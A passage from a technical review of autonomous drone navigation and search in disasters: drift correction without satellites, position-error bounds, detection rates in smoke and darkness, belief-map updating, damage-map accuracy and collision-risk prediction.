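Werner and colleagues used a stored map to correct drift in the SPRIN-D Fully Autonomous Flight Challenge. The contest required a drone to follow a 9-kilometre course below 25 metres, without satellites or a practice flight to map the area. Their system worked like this:

1. Lidar built a map of the drone's immediate surroundings, a square 30 to 60 metres across.
2. The software marked places where the height changed by more than 5 metres, such as the edges of buildings and trees.
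3. It compared these edges with the same kind of edges in a stored height map, using the compass to line up the two.
4. It kept many possible positions in memory, moved each one according to the measured movement of the drone, and favoured those where the edges matched.

The system won the contest. It flew for kilometres through streets, forest and open fields with much less drift than odometry alone. Tall objects are good landmarks after most floods because buildings and trees usually remain standing, but after an earthquake, the tallest buildings on the map may have collapsed.

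*SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes matching features such as roads, buildings and rivers. The software labels each feature as present, absent or unknown in each part of the view. Suppose the drone is above a road and a railway, but smoke hides the railway. If the software labelled the railway absent, a wrong place with only a road could score higher than the right one. With the "unknown" label, the hidden part counts neither for nor against a match.

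The evidence for this comes only from computer-generated maps. In 220 trials, the software picked the right place from ten similar candidates 58.6% of the time when it compared general descriptions of the places, and 94.5% to 95.5% of the time when it compared the layout of their features. Adding the "unknown" label raised correct matches from 209 to 210, which could easily be chance. The idea still makes sense, but it would take harder tests to show how much it helps.

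The label also does not solve the problem of changed terrain. If the map shows a bridge and the camera clearly shows a gap, the bridge is marked absent rather than unknown, and the mismatch counts against the correct location. Trukhina and Vashkelis propose giving less weight to older map features, but a flood can make even a week-old map wrong.

A wrong match has the same effect as spoofing, so the software must be able to reject doubtful matches. Trukhina and Vashkelis would accept a match only if the probability that it is wrong is below *M* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from accepting a false match and *M* the harm from rejecting a true one. If accepting a false match is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the limit is 5%. The rule requires realistic probabilities, which their experiment did not provide.

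### Why eight metres matters

Suppose the drone has flown 800 metres without satellites and its estimated position has drifted by 1% of that distance, or 8 metres. If the team has told it to stay within 5 metres of a point on the map, the software could place it exactly at that point while it was 3 metres outside the permitted area. The same error could leave a drone 5 metres outside a geofence while the software showed it 3 metres inside.

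Positioning error affects Nelson and colleagues' five-metre workspace less than it affects a geofence drawn on a map. The workspace moves with each request, so only the drift since the last request matters, whereas the geofence is subject to the whole error.

Drift depends on the distance flown, not the distance from home. The drone flies 7.2 kilometres to search the east bank, including the journey there and back. At 1% of that distance, the drift could reach 72 metres, enough to put the drone over the wrong bank of many rivers, although errors on opposite legs of the search may partly cancel out.

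A second safeguard does not protect against a position error if it uses the same position estimate. Ramos Silva and Burke's server and the autopilot each have a geofence, but a position error affects both. It can also make the planning checks ineffective, so a drone that brakes for the mapped edge of the smoke may stop 8 metres inside it. Safeguards that measure distances directly from the aircraft are less vulnerable to these errors. If a sensor detects a wall 2 metres ahead, the drone can stop in time even if its estimated coordinates are wrong.

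A drone returning home heads for where it estimates the launch point to be, and it continues to drift as it flies. If it drifts 8 metres on the way out and 8 metres on the way back, and the errors add up, it lands 16 metres from the launch point. If it launched from a levee 10 metres wide, it will probably land in the water. A marker at the launch point that the camera can recognise would help with the last few metres, if the drone gets close enough to see it.

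The return of a good satellite signal can also create a risk. When the drone comes out from under the bridge, the new position may differ from the drifted estimate by 8 metres. If the software adopts the new position at once, the autopilot may suddenly move the drone 8 metres while it is beside a pier. Qian and colleagues' software avoids such jumps by gradually increasing the influence of GPS.

### Putting a limit on the error

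Aviation handles uncertain positions with *integrity monitoring*, which calculates how large the error could be and raises an alarm if it could be too large. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, explain the two numbers involved. The *protection level* is a bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability, even if there is an undetected fault. The *alert limit* is the largest error the operation can tolerate. When the protection level is above the alert limit, the system marks the position as unavailable.

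Satellite receivers can detect faulty signals because they usually receive more signals than they need. Four satellites are enough to calculate a position. With a fifth, the receiver can check whether all five signals agree, and a large disagreement means that at least one is faulty. This method is called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, and in crewed aircraft it alerts pilots to GPS inconsistencies, as *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) explains.

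A fault can still pass the check if it happens to fit the other signals. The protection level therefore has one part for ordinary random errors and another for a hidden fault:

protection level = *k*σ + *g*λ

Here σ is the typical random error in the position, and *k* is chosen so that random errors larger than *k*σ are rare enough. λ is the largest disagreement that the check might plausibly miss, and *g* is the position error that the worst fault causes for each unit of disagreement. Suppose σ is 0.5 metres, *k* is 5, *g* is 0.6 metres and λ is 8. The protection level is then 2.5 + 4.8 = 7.3 metres. A drone that stays 10 metres inside its geofence can continue, but one that stays only 5 metres inside has to treat its position as unavailable, even if the true error is a few centimetres.

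#### Why cameras are harder

Bruvik and colleagues adapted this method to an aircraft that finds the corners of a runway with a camera and calculates its position from them. They ran into several problems that satellite positioning does not have.

The four corners provide eight measurements, two each, and the software has to calculate six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. If one corner is wrong, the other three still provide the six measurements needed. Two corners would provide only four, so the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time.

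Records show how often satellites develop faults, but no comparable records exist for neural networks that pick out points in an image. Bruvik and colleagues therefore had to assume a failure rate. They also assumed that each point fails independently, but smoke or glare can easily spoil several points together. If a network picks out four corners and each fails independently in 1% of images, two or more fail together in about 0.06% of images. If every failure is instead caused by smoke that hides all four corners, they fail together in 1% of images, about 17 times as often.

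Camera navigation is even harder along a riverbank than at a runway, because the positions of a runway's corners are known in advance, while visual-inertial odometry has to estimate the positions of the points it tracks. *PASS* (2026), which presents a flight simulator for this research, describes existing resources as insufficient for testing camera navigation and its integrity together, even for runways.

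*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on vehicles in road tunnels, proposes a rule with three modes. The mode is "nominal" if the error bound is within the alert limit and other checks pass, "degraded" if the bound is too large, and "fallback" if the bound is invalid. A drone could slow down and stay further from the fence in degraded mode, and land in fallback mode. The paper also warns against claiming integrity without evidence of how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it raises an alarm.

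#### A warning without a bound

A simpler monitor can at least detect when the camera is losing track of the drone's position. D'Angelo and colleagues calculate how much information the images provide about that position in each of three directions. If any of the three values falls below a threshold, the software flags a possible problem, and if the value stays low, it marks the position estimate as degraded. The status returns to normal only after all three values have stayed above a higher threshold for a while, which keeps it from switching back and forth.

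The drone then creates its own landmarks by dropping small markers on the floor or pressing a sponge against a wall to leave a visible mark. In corridor tests with five runs for each set-up, the full system reduced the position error by about 35%. An external motion-capture system was steering the drone, so the tests do not show that it could have flown safely using its own position estimate. In 900 simulated runs, flying more slowly and leaving marks were each associated with fewer complete failures.

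This monitor gives a warning but no limit on the position error in metres, so the software cannot compare its output with the distance to a geofence. Marking a wall also requires the drone to fly up to it while its position is in doubt. Marking at the first warning is therefore safer than waiting for confirmation, even if it wastes a few markers.

### When the radio fails too

The concrete and rock that block satellite signals also weaken the drone's radio link, so a drone in a basement or tunnel may lose both. The autopilot then cannot reliably hover or fly home, because doing either requires a good position estimate. With the radio link down, the operator cannot take over, and the drone cannot reach any language model running on a remote computer.

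The consumer-drone system in *Remote Autonomy* is particularly exposed to this. It avoids modifying the aircraft by running the visual-inertial odometry and obstacle avoidance in an app on the handheld remote control. If the link fails, the drone loses both and has only the manufacturer's safeguards. Even losing one important video frame can make the picture useless for a minute or more. With a working link, the delay between sending a command and seeing the resulting movement averaged 839 milliseconds, which is too long for steering directly by video, so the operator moves a virtual target that the drone follows. The design is sensible for an open hall, but a drone entering a collapsed building should run its essential software on board.

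Voigt and Surmann (2026), in *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs*, trained a neural network to steer a drone towards the exit after it loses its link. They recorded panoramic video along routes towards the exit in mines, industrial buildings, fire training sites and other places. Each panorama gave many training pictures facing different ways, and the network learned to estimate how far the drone should turn to face the way out. Its average error on test images was about 10 degrees.

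The network has serious weaknesses. It can mistake glare or a reflection for an opening. When the camera faces a wall, the picture may not show whether the way out is to the left or the right. The network also uses one picture at a time and has no memory, so the drone could return repeatedly to the same dead end. The recordings included darkness and soot but no drifting smoke or rubble.

In a real test, a small drone crossed an unfamiliar laboratory and flew through a doorway without a collision. But the network ran on a separate computer that received the drone's pictures and sent back commands over Wi-Fi, so the test depended on the kind of link that the system is meant to handle losing. Voigt and Surmann found that a small onboard computer could run the network fast enough, but they have not yet flown the drone that way. They also assume that visual-inertial odometry keeps the drone stable,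 which smoke or darkness could prevent.

Recommended safeguards include a geofence, a speed limit, an emergency stop and human authority over decisions. Inside a building with no radio or satellite signal, the speed limit and emergency stop can still work on board. However, the geofence depends on a position estimate that drifts, and the drone cannot contact the human.

On a short indoor flight, it may be better for the drone to first try going back the way it came. It has already found that route clear, and its drift over a few dozen metres should be small if the cameras or radar are working. It would then use the learned steering only if smoke or a fallen ceiling had blocked the way back.

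## How can a search or damage map mislead the drone and its users?

A search map can be wrong even when the drone has its exact position. If the software overestimates how well the camera detects people, a pass that finds no one lowers the estimated probability that someone is there too far, and the drone moves on. Damage maps can also be wrong, for example when software grades a house using pixels from the garden next door, and in both cases the finished map looks normal.

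### What an empty pass is worth

Suppose the belief map gives a 30% probability that the missing person is in a certain cell below the broken bridge, and the software assumes a 70% probability of detecting them if they are there. In 1,000 searches that start this way, the person is in the cell 300 times, and the drone finds them 210 times and misses them 90 times. In the other 700 searches, the cell is empty. The drone therefore sees nobody in 790 searches, and the person is there in 90 of those. This is why the update rule lowers the probability to 90/790, or about 11%, after an empty pass.

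Now suppose tree canopy or smoke has cut the true probability of detection to 30%. The drone finds the person in only 90 of the 300 searches and misses them in 210. The correct probability that the person is there after an empty pass is then 210/910, or about 23%. The map still shows 11%, because an empty picture looks the same whether or not the probability of detection has dropped.

The mistake affects other cells too. If the person must be somewhere on the map, lowering one cell's probability raises the others. Suppose the next cell started at 15% and the same canopy covers both cells. With the assumed detection rate, the next cell rises to 19%, so the drone goes there. With the true rate, it rises to only 16.5%, so the drone should have kept searching the first cell, which is still at 23%.

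The drone can be right to leave a smoky cell if the next cell is clear. The chance that the next pass finds the person is the probability that they are in the cell multiplied by the probability of detecting them if they are there. That is about 7% in the smoky cell (0.23 × 0.3) and 12% in the clear one (0.165 × 0.7). But the map should still show a 23% chance that the person is in the smoky cell, so that someone sends a ground team or a drone with a different sensor.

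Repeating the pass widens the gap. After two empty passes, the map shows about a 4% chance that someone is in the cell, while the correct figure is 17% if the passes are independent. They often aren't. Suppose the detection rate is 30% because 30% of the cell is open ground and dense trees hide the rest. The first pass has already found anyone in the open, so further passes from the same height add nothing, and the correct figure stays at 23%.

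Search teams have run into this problem at sea. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. In 2011, a new analysis allowed for the possibility that both beacons had failed and gave a high probability to an area the ships had already covered. Searchers found the wreck there.

Some planning research leaves out missed detections. *Terrain-Informed UAV Path Planning for Mountain Search* uses a yes-or-no model, in which the camera detects the person if they are inside a square on the ground. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of comparing flight paths. But on a belief map used in a real search, a single pass that found no one would set a cell's probability to zero, and no later clue could raise it, because each update multiplies the previous value.

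### How often does the camera miss someone?

The probability of detection depends heavily on conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three person detectors on two standard sets of aerial photographs, one taken from high above wild terrain and one from lower down, and then on the same photographs with synthetic smoke, dust, rain and darkness added. They fixed each detector's confidence threshold on clear images beforehand, as a rescue team would have to. The table gives the *recall*, the share of people in the images that the detectors found, at the most severe level of each effect.

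| Condition | High-altitude images | Lower-altitude images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 74.5–79.2% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Smoke | 14.8–40.7% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Dust | 7.1–10.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Muddy-water tint | 2.4–16.3% | 7.4–19.1% |
| Rain | 0.3–5.6% | 77.8–85.5% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The smoke in this test let through about a quarter of the light, so the fall from 70% to 30% in the worked example is realistic. The low-light images had less than a twentieth of the original light, which the researchers compare to a dim dusk rather than full darkness. The two rain figures differ mostly because the streaks and blur grew with the size of the image, so they were several times larger, relative to the people pictured, in the high-altitude set.

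Synthetic smoke only approximates real smoke, but one detector did just as badly on real night images, finding 2 of 759 people in 300 drone photographs taken at dusk or at night. Those were city scenes, unlike the detector's training images, so darkness may not explain every miss. Further training on artificially darkened photographs raised recall at the darkest synthetic level from zero to between 5.9% and 18.8%. On the real night images, the retrained detector found 4 people instead of 2.

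Most of these misses give the operator no sign of an error. When the detectors found someone in a degraded image, they usually still placed the box correctly, but they drew no box around the people they missed. An operator therefore could not tell an empty riverbank from one where the detector had missed someone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the ambient light on the aircraft, which takes few resources. The software could then lower its assumed probability of detection as the light fades, so if this kind of detector found no one during a pass at dusk, the belief map would barely change.

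The camera usually photographs a spot several times during a pass, so the probability of detecting a person over the whole pass also differs from recall in single images. If its misses were independent, a detector that finds 30% of people per image would have an 83% chance of finding a person in at least one of five images. But the same smoke or branch often hides the person in all five, so a team should measure detection over whole passes, with people in known positions.

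#### New places and people who lie still

Detectors also lose accuracy in places they were not trained on, and published tests can hide this. Venkat and Anjali (2026) found in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* that 66 of the 103 test images in a modified release of the high-altitude set were exact copies of training images. In a thermal dataset, the published split put images from every recording session in both the training and the test data. When they assigned each session to only one of the two, a small detector's recall fell from 32.7% to 12.3%. They had to infer the sessions from file names and call this comparison exploratory.

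YOLO11n, a widely used detector that may be small enough for onboard computers, did better under the same stricter rules. It found 54.5% of people in thermal images, with 0.14 false alarms per image. In colour images from new locations, it found 45.1%, with 0.87 false alarms per image. Sending its 16 best candidates to a larger model on the ground raised the share found in colour images to 53.7%.

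Choosing a threshold that works at every location was harder, because thresholds that met a false-alarm target at one location produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms at others.

Their field test is small but the most relevant to a disaster. A drone filmed one person walking along a trail in red clothing, and later one person keeping still in several poses. From 117 metres up, the best set-up ranked the walker among its top 16 candidates in 92% of frames. A still person in earth-coloured clothes, filmed from 60 metres or higher, was among the top 16 in at most 7.5% of frames. With a bright vest, that rose to as much as 100% from 90 metres, but no more than 33% from 117 metres.

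Venkat and Anjali work for the company that funded the study, and they filmed at one site on two days. They report that their own detector did clearly worse than the standard one. Pose, clothing, height and cover all changed between clips, so the test cannot show which mattered most. But an injured survivor covered in mud is more like the still person than the walker. If the probability of detection is 7.5%, a pass that finds no one should lower the probability that someone is in a cell from 30% to only about 28%.

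Researchers ran a detector over 18,759 drone images from the search in Japan for a hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84% of people in the standard high-altitude image set, but in this search, according to Venkat and Anjali's summary, it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) notes that she was presumed injured, so she might not have had a normal outline and would probably have been covered in dirt and leaves. The forest canopy was also dense.

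#### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras do not need daylight, and they can find people whom colour cameras miss. The best result under trees comes from a method that combines many thermal images taken along the flight path, which blurs out the leaves and leaves the warm body visible. Venkat and Anjali report that a drone using this method found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments, with one false alert. But the drone flew at about 35 metres and 1 metre per second, and covered about 6 hectares in eight flights. The drone in the earlier example covers 14 hectares in one flight, at five times the speed. The method also needs accurate camera positions, which are hard to get if satellite positioning fails.

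Several drones can share the work. *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* describes six thermal drones following two people who walked side by side through dense forest. The swarm's detections were correct 92.3% of the time, and its recall was similar. All six drones used satellite positioning corrected to within a few centimetres.

A thermal camera can find a person only if they look warmer than the ground. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) warns that thermal cameras may miss people who are wearing insulated clothing or who have died. It shows these limits in paired images from a 2025 search in Alaska. Thermal detectors also have trouble with new settings. *Human Detection in UAV Thermal Imagery* reports that they tend to do well within one dataset but lose accuracy when researchers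 combine several.

A belief map needs a separate probability of detection for each sensor, height and set of conditions. If a thermal camera detects no one on a night pass, that may be good evidence that no lightly dressed person is in the open, but poor evidence that no one in a thick, wet coat is under a roof.

### Clues from a language model

A camera can also pick up clues to where a person might be. If the missing man went out to secure his boat, he is more likely to be near a jetty. A vision-language model can recognise such clues without being trained on each one, and software can add them to the belief map. But the model may mistake a log for a boat or put the jetty in the wrong place.

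Counting the same mistake several times is especially harmful. Suppose the map gives a cell a 2% chance of containing the missing person, and the software assumes a sighting is ten times as likely to be reported if the person is there as if they are not. One sighting raises the chance to 17%. If a bush triggers the same false sighting in three consecutive frames, and the software treats them as independent, the chance rises to 95%. Such repeats are likely, because Venkat and Anjali's best colour set-up would produce about 77 false detections a minute at two frames per second, many of them probably of the same few objects.

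#### Separating hints from evidence

*Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes AeroBelief, a system that keeps two maps. The *intuition layer* holds hints about the surroundings, such as a building façade when the target is an air conditioner. The *evidence layer* holds only likely sightings of the target itself. Before adding a sighting to the evidence layer, the software checks that it fits the surroundings, has the target's distinguishing features and includes the whole object rather than a part. If the sighting fails, the software treats it as a hint instead.

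Hints fade with time, while evidence stays until the flight ends. When several views cover the same cell, the software keeps the highest score instead of adding them up, so repeated views of the same bush don't keep raising its score. The drone follows hints while it has little evidence and gives evidence more weight as it accumulates. A separate process pushes the drone towards unexplored ground, regardless of what the hint and evidence layers show.

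In simulator tests of AeroBelief, the drone had up to 150 actions to find an object within a 50-metre search radius, and succeeded if it chose to stop within 20 metres of the object. It succeeded in 21.6% of searches, compared with 19.5% for the best earlier system. It came within 20 metres at some point in 35.6% of searches, so it often reached the right area without recognising it.

In a smaller test of 200 searches, the full system succeeded in 25.0%, a version without the evidence layer in 19.5%, and one without either layer in 15.5%. The full system succeeded in 11 more searches than the version without the evidence layer, and part of that difference could be luck. Collisions ended 28% of the full system's flights.

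Values in the evidence layer can rise but never fall during a flight, which is a weakness for rescue work. This suits a fixed object such as an air conditioner, which is still there when a wall briefly hides it. But the layer would also retain a false sighting of a person, or a true sighting of someone who has since walked away. The layers hold scores rather than probabilities, so a team leader could not read them as the chance that someone is in a cell.

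#### Spreading out uncertain clues

Vianello, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues (2026), in *SkySearcher*, use a true probability map. It works like this:

1. Before takeoff, a large language model in the cloud lists the target, useful clues and how far from each clue the target is likely to be. For "find the rowing boat in the lake", the clues might be a lake, a shore and a dock.
2. During the flight, a small vision-language model on the drone looks for the target and the clues in each picture.
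3. The software projects each clue onto the ground. Its exact position is uncertain, so the software spreads it evenly over an oval area and lets it fade outside.
4. The probability rises at the expected distance from the clue. A clue that the drone has already seen in the same place counts for less.
5. If the target is not in the picture, the software multiplies the probability of every cell in view by 0.9. Cells out of view get no penalty. The software then rescales the whole map so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

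Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to assuming a 10% probability of detection. A look that finds nothing lowers a cell's probability only from 30% to about 28%, and it takes about a dozen such looks to reach the 11% of the earlier example. This caution protects against unnoticed misses but requires more looks in good visibility. Because the factor is the same in clear air and in smoke, the map still doesn't account for the quality of each look.

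In a simulator, the system completed 81.3% of 107 searches, finishing within 5 metres of the target, while the best of three rival systems completed 22.5%. The system's success rate fell to 29.6% when its planner ignored the clues and only covered new ground. Adding the clues raised the rate to 54.2%, and also rewarding the drone for looking again at promising places from a new angle produced the rest of the improvement.

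The 81.3% does not mean that SkySearcher is four times as good as AeroBelief, because the tests differed. Both teams drew on the same benchmark, but Vianello and colleagues used four of its environments and added details about the surroundings to the descriptions, such as a bicycle "in front of the porch". Their system relies on such details. A team leader often has some of this information, though in a disaster it may be out of date.

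They also made one real flight, over an area of 22 by 20 metres. The vision-language model, the map and the planner all ran on the drone, but a human pilot used precise satellite positioning to fly it to each viewpoint the planner chose. The drone ended less than a metre from the target.

#### Advice instead of orders

A second drone flying higher can build the map for one searching near the ground. Some systems have used such maps to give the lower drone a destination, so when the map is wrong, the drone goes to the wrong place. *BGC-Nav* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the map only to make the lower drone more likely to choose some directions, and the drone ignores the map once its own camera detects the target or a clue.

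The system was tested on 600 simulated search-and-rescue tasks, where success meant getting within 15 metres of a victim. It succeeded in 14.6% of tasks that started less than 200 metres from the victim and 13.2% of longer ones. A single drone with the same low-level navigation succeeded in 12.6% and 4.5%, respectively.

Hao and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how highly the overhead map had ranked the victim's true location. With good maps, treating the map as advice raised the drone's success rate from 8.9% to 25.4%. With poor maps, the drone succeeded in 3.7% of tasks without the map, 3.1% when it treated the map as advice, and 1.9% when it was ordered to follow the map. A rescue team cannot sort its maps this way, because it does not know where the victim is.

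The system also lowers the value of places the drone has already visited. After 12 steps within 60 metres of a cell, about 37% of the cell's extra attraction remains. The system counts these steps by the drone's position, regardless of what its camera could see, so 12 steps through thick smoke would make a place look as thoroughly searched as 12 steps in clear air.

### When a damage map is wrong

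Damage maps guide decisions about where to search and which roads to use. Robin Murphy's group at Texas A&M University built the damage-grading system mentioned earlier, which covered 222 buildings after Hurricane Debby and 193 after Hurricane Helene in 2024. The system starts with a map stitched from aerial photographs and existing building outlines. It gives every pixel a damage grade, then adds up the grades inside each outline to grade the building. If an outline is off by half the width of a house, about half the pixels inside it belong to something else.

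Before the hurricanes, the group tested the system on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* reports a *macro F1* of 0.554. This score runs from 0 to 1 and weights the five damage grades equally, however rare each one is. Random guessing scored 0.175. With uncorrected outlines, the system's score fell to 0.524.

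After Hurricane Helene, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, corrected the outlines of 46 buildings in Dekle Beach, Florida, by hand, making 13 separate adjustments. When they ran the system with and without the corrections, 18 of the 46 labels (39.1%) differed. The group's other paper describes this as a 39.1% loss of performance, but the comparison counted changed labels without checking which were right. The much smaller drop on the test set suggests that the usual loss of accuracy is lower.

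The alignment error between building outlines and drone maps varies from place to place, so moving the whole map a few metres does not fix it. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (2024) measured this error for 21,619 building outlines in 51 drone maps from nine disasters. Position drift can also make a search map wrong. A drone that flies one strip 8 metres to the side of its planned path can leave an 8-metre gap that the belief map records as searched.

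#### A larger exercise in 2026

In May 2026 the group tried a newer version in an exercise that trained 23 drone teams in Florida and Missouri. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports results from nine maps containing 320 buildings. The system's *micro F1* for buildings, which here is the share labelled correctly, was 0.834, and the researchers call the system mature. But only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that labelled every building undamaged could have scored as high as 0.90. The exercise is good evidence that the system runs quickly when real teams use it, but weak evidence that it recognises damage.

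The system greatly overestimated road damage. It labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%, and on one map it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. The main cause seems to have been that the road lines did not line up with the photographs, so the software graded the verge or the central strip instead of the tarmac. Shadows, dark road surfaces and overhanging trees added to the errors. The researchers consider this part of the system unfit for real use. A road falsely labelled "destroyed" could lead an ambulance to take a longer route.

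The researchers want a person skilled in machine learning to review every map before it goes out. That seems wise, because the people who receive the maps may not question them. Before the 2025 hurricane season, the researchers trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about how the team had evaluated the model. Most wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing procedures.

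Even careful human damage labels depend on whether the image came from a drone or a satellite. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini and Murphy, 2025) compared labels from both kinds of image for the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The labels differed for 29% of buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20%. A satellite map that shows few damaged houses is therefore a poor reason to skip a neighbourhood.

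Other deployments have published less about accuracy. Manzini and colleagues know of one other drone damage-assessment system in operational use, which analysed four maps after the 2024 floods in Valencia. *FlyGuys and TerraFort Cut Disaster Damage Assessments from Months to Days* (McNabb, 2026) reports the two companies' claim that they cut damage assessment from months to 10 days after Super Typhoon Sinlaku. *The Strongest Hurricane in Jamaica's History Met Its Match* (2026), a blog post by the mapping company Esri, describes a local drone charity's response to Hurricane Melissa in October 2025.

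### How old is the map?

A map that was accurate when the drone took the pictures can be wrong by the time someone uses it. In the 2026 exercise, the analysis took three and a half minutes on average, but uploading the images took about an hour with the phone networks intact. After the 2024 hurricanes, uploading took about a day. Murphy's group therefore recommends running the analysis in the field, beside the drone team.

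How much the delay matters depends on what the map shows. A collapsed house will still be collapsed tomorrow, so a day-old damage map can be useful for planning repairs. Other things change much faster:

- A person walking at 3 km/h covers 50 metres a minute. They can cross a 30-metre search strip in 36 seconds, and walk 800 metres during the sixteen minutes that the example drone spends searching.
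- If a river rises half a metre in an hour and the bank slopes by 1 metre in 50, the waterline moves 25 metres inland. A dry path on an hour-old map may be under water.
- Smoke drifting at 3 metres per second travels 180 metres in a minute, so a smoke map needs a forecast as well as a recent observation.

A belief map for people can account for their movement between observations. Suppose the searched cell is at 11%, the cells on either side are at 19%, and a person has a 20% chance each minute of moving to a neighbouring cell, with either direction equally likely. After one minute, the searched cell has 80% of its own probability plus 10% of each neighbour's, or about 13%. Without new observations, a searched area slowly becomes worth searching again. The assumed rate of movement should be near zero for someone trapped or unconscious, and much higher for a frightened teenager trying to get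 home.

Few of the systems described here do this. Vianello and colleagues assume that the target does not move. Hao and colleagues average new overhead views with old ones, so their map is slow to show changes. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets operators reset a search strategy when the person may have moved, and that penalizes finding nothing only after the drones have covered enough ground.

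An easier improvement is for the software to store more than a probability for each cell, by also recording when the drone last looked, from what height, with which sensor and through how much smoke. It can then correct the probability if the assumed detection rate turns out to be wrong. It can also give the team leader a more useful report than "east bank clear", such as "searched between 14:07 and 14:23, with poor visibility in the two strips nearest the bridge".

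## How does a drone predict risk and avoid moving hazards?

A hazard map shows where hazards were when the drone last looked, even if it records the time of each observation. To avoid a moving hazard, the drone has to estimate where the hazard will be when their paths meet. Simple geometry gives a usable estimate for a solid object such as another drone, but fire and smoke need a forecast. Some serious dangers, such as a rescue helicopter, are often missing from the map.

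### Closest approach

Suppose the search drone is flying at 8 metres per second. Another drone is 60 metres ahead and 35 metres to the right, crossing to the left at 4 metres per second. They are 69 metres apart, but the risk of collision depends on how close they will get if neither changes course.

Let *p* be the other drone's position relative to the search drone, and *v* its relative velocity. Measured to the right and ahead, *p* is (35, 60) and *v* is (−4, −8). The −8 comes from the search drone's own speed, which closes the gap ahead by 8 metres every second. The time of closest approach is:

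*t* = −(*p* · *v*) / |*v*|² = (35 × 4 + 60 × 8) / (4² + 8²) = 7.75 seconds

By then the other drone's relative position is (4, −2), so they pass about 4.5 metres apart. If the search drone slows to 5 metres per second straight away, they pass about 10 metres apart instead. A negative *t* would mean the drones were already moving apart.

The formula assumes both aircraft hold their speed and direction. A person on foot may turn at any moment, so the software must keep repeating the calculation.

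### Risk by direction and time

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFly*, use closest approach to train a neural network that steers a drone through moving obstacles:

1. In a simulator, where the true position and velocity of every obstacle are available, the software calculates the time *t* and distance *d* of closest approach to each one.
2. It converts these into a score between 0 and 1, equal to e^(−α*t*) × (1 − *d*/*r*)². Here *r* is a safe distance, made up of the drone's radius, the obstacle's radius and a buffer, and α sets how quickly the score fades for encounters further in the future. If *d* is larger than *r*, the score is zero. With a safe distance of 6 metres, a pass at 4.5 metres scores 0.06 before the time factor, and a pass at 1.5 metres scores 0.56.
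3. It divides the camera's view into 15 directions and the planning period into five time slots, then fills in a score for each of the 75 combinations. This is the *risk field*.
4. The network learns to predict the field from recent depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance.
5. On a real drone, the true positions are no longer available. The network predicts the field and proposes one short path in each direction, and the software marks down the directions with high predicted risk. It does this 50 times a second.

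The time slots help because a gap that is open now may have closed by the time the drone gets there. During training, the software checks each proposed path against the field for the time when the drone would arrive. In flight, it chooses between directions more crudely, using the highest risk in any time slot, so the drone may reject a direction that would have cleared in time.

In simulation, the drone reached its goal in 94% of flights among 90 fixed obstacles, but in only 67% among 60 obstacles moving at 1 to 4 metres per second. The best of four rival systems succeeded in 44% of flights among the moving obstacles. The paper reports 50 trials per scene, but 50 flights cannot produce a 67% success rate, so the true number of trials is unclear. When the researchers kept the predicted field but stopped using it to shape the paths in training, success among the moving obstacles fell from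 67% to 48%. When they removed the field, it fell to 36%.

The whole calculation took 14 milliseconds on one small onboard computer and 9 on another. Language models are far slower, so this kind of avoidance cannot wait for their output. Ai and colleagues also flew a real drone through a forest where two people were walking, and the drone passed behind one of them instead of stopping. They give no success rate for the real flights.

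### Forecasting fire and smoke

A planner needs a hazard map for each future moment to avoid a smoke plume, because a plume has no single position or speed from which to calculate closest approach.

One way to make these maps is to simulate the fire. *FIRE-VLM* (Webb, Habibpour and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated landscape from terrain heights, maps of burnable vegetation and a model in which fire and wind affect each other. Running such a model many times with slightly different winds gives probabilities. If a cell is burning at 14:20 in 30 of 100 runs, its risk on the 14:20 map is 30%.

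Uncertainty about where smoke will be grows quickly. If the wind carries it at between 2 and 4 metres per second, the edge of the plume will have moved 120 to 240 metres after one minute and 600 to 1,200 metres after five. A forecast made at takeoff is therefore of little use near the end of a twenty-minute flight unless it is corrected with new observations.

### Making danger expensive

Many planners penalize routes that pass through danger. *VULCAN* (Liu and Yan, 2026) describes such a system for teams of robots searching burning buildings. Each cell of its hazard map combines temperature, smoke density and the uncertainty of the measurements, so places that the sensors measure poorly count as more dangerous. A vision-language model assigns each robot an area to explore, and conventional software plans the route.

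The route planner simulates a wave spreading across the map. The wave's speed in each cell is 1/(1 + α*H*), where *H* is the hazard and α sets how strongly the hazard slows the wave. The robot follows the wave's fastest route. With α = 4 and *H* = 0.5, the speed is one third, so the wave takes as long to cross one metre as it would to cross three metres of clear air.

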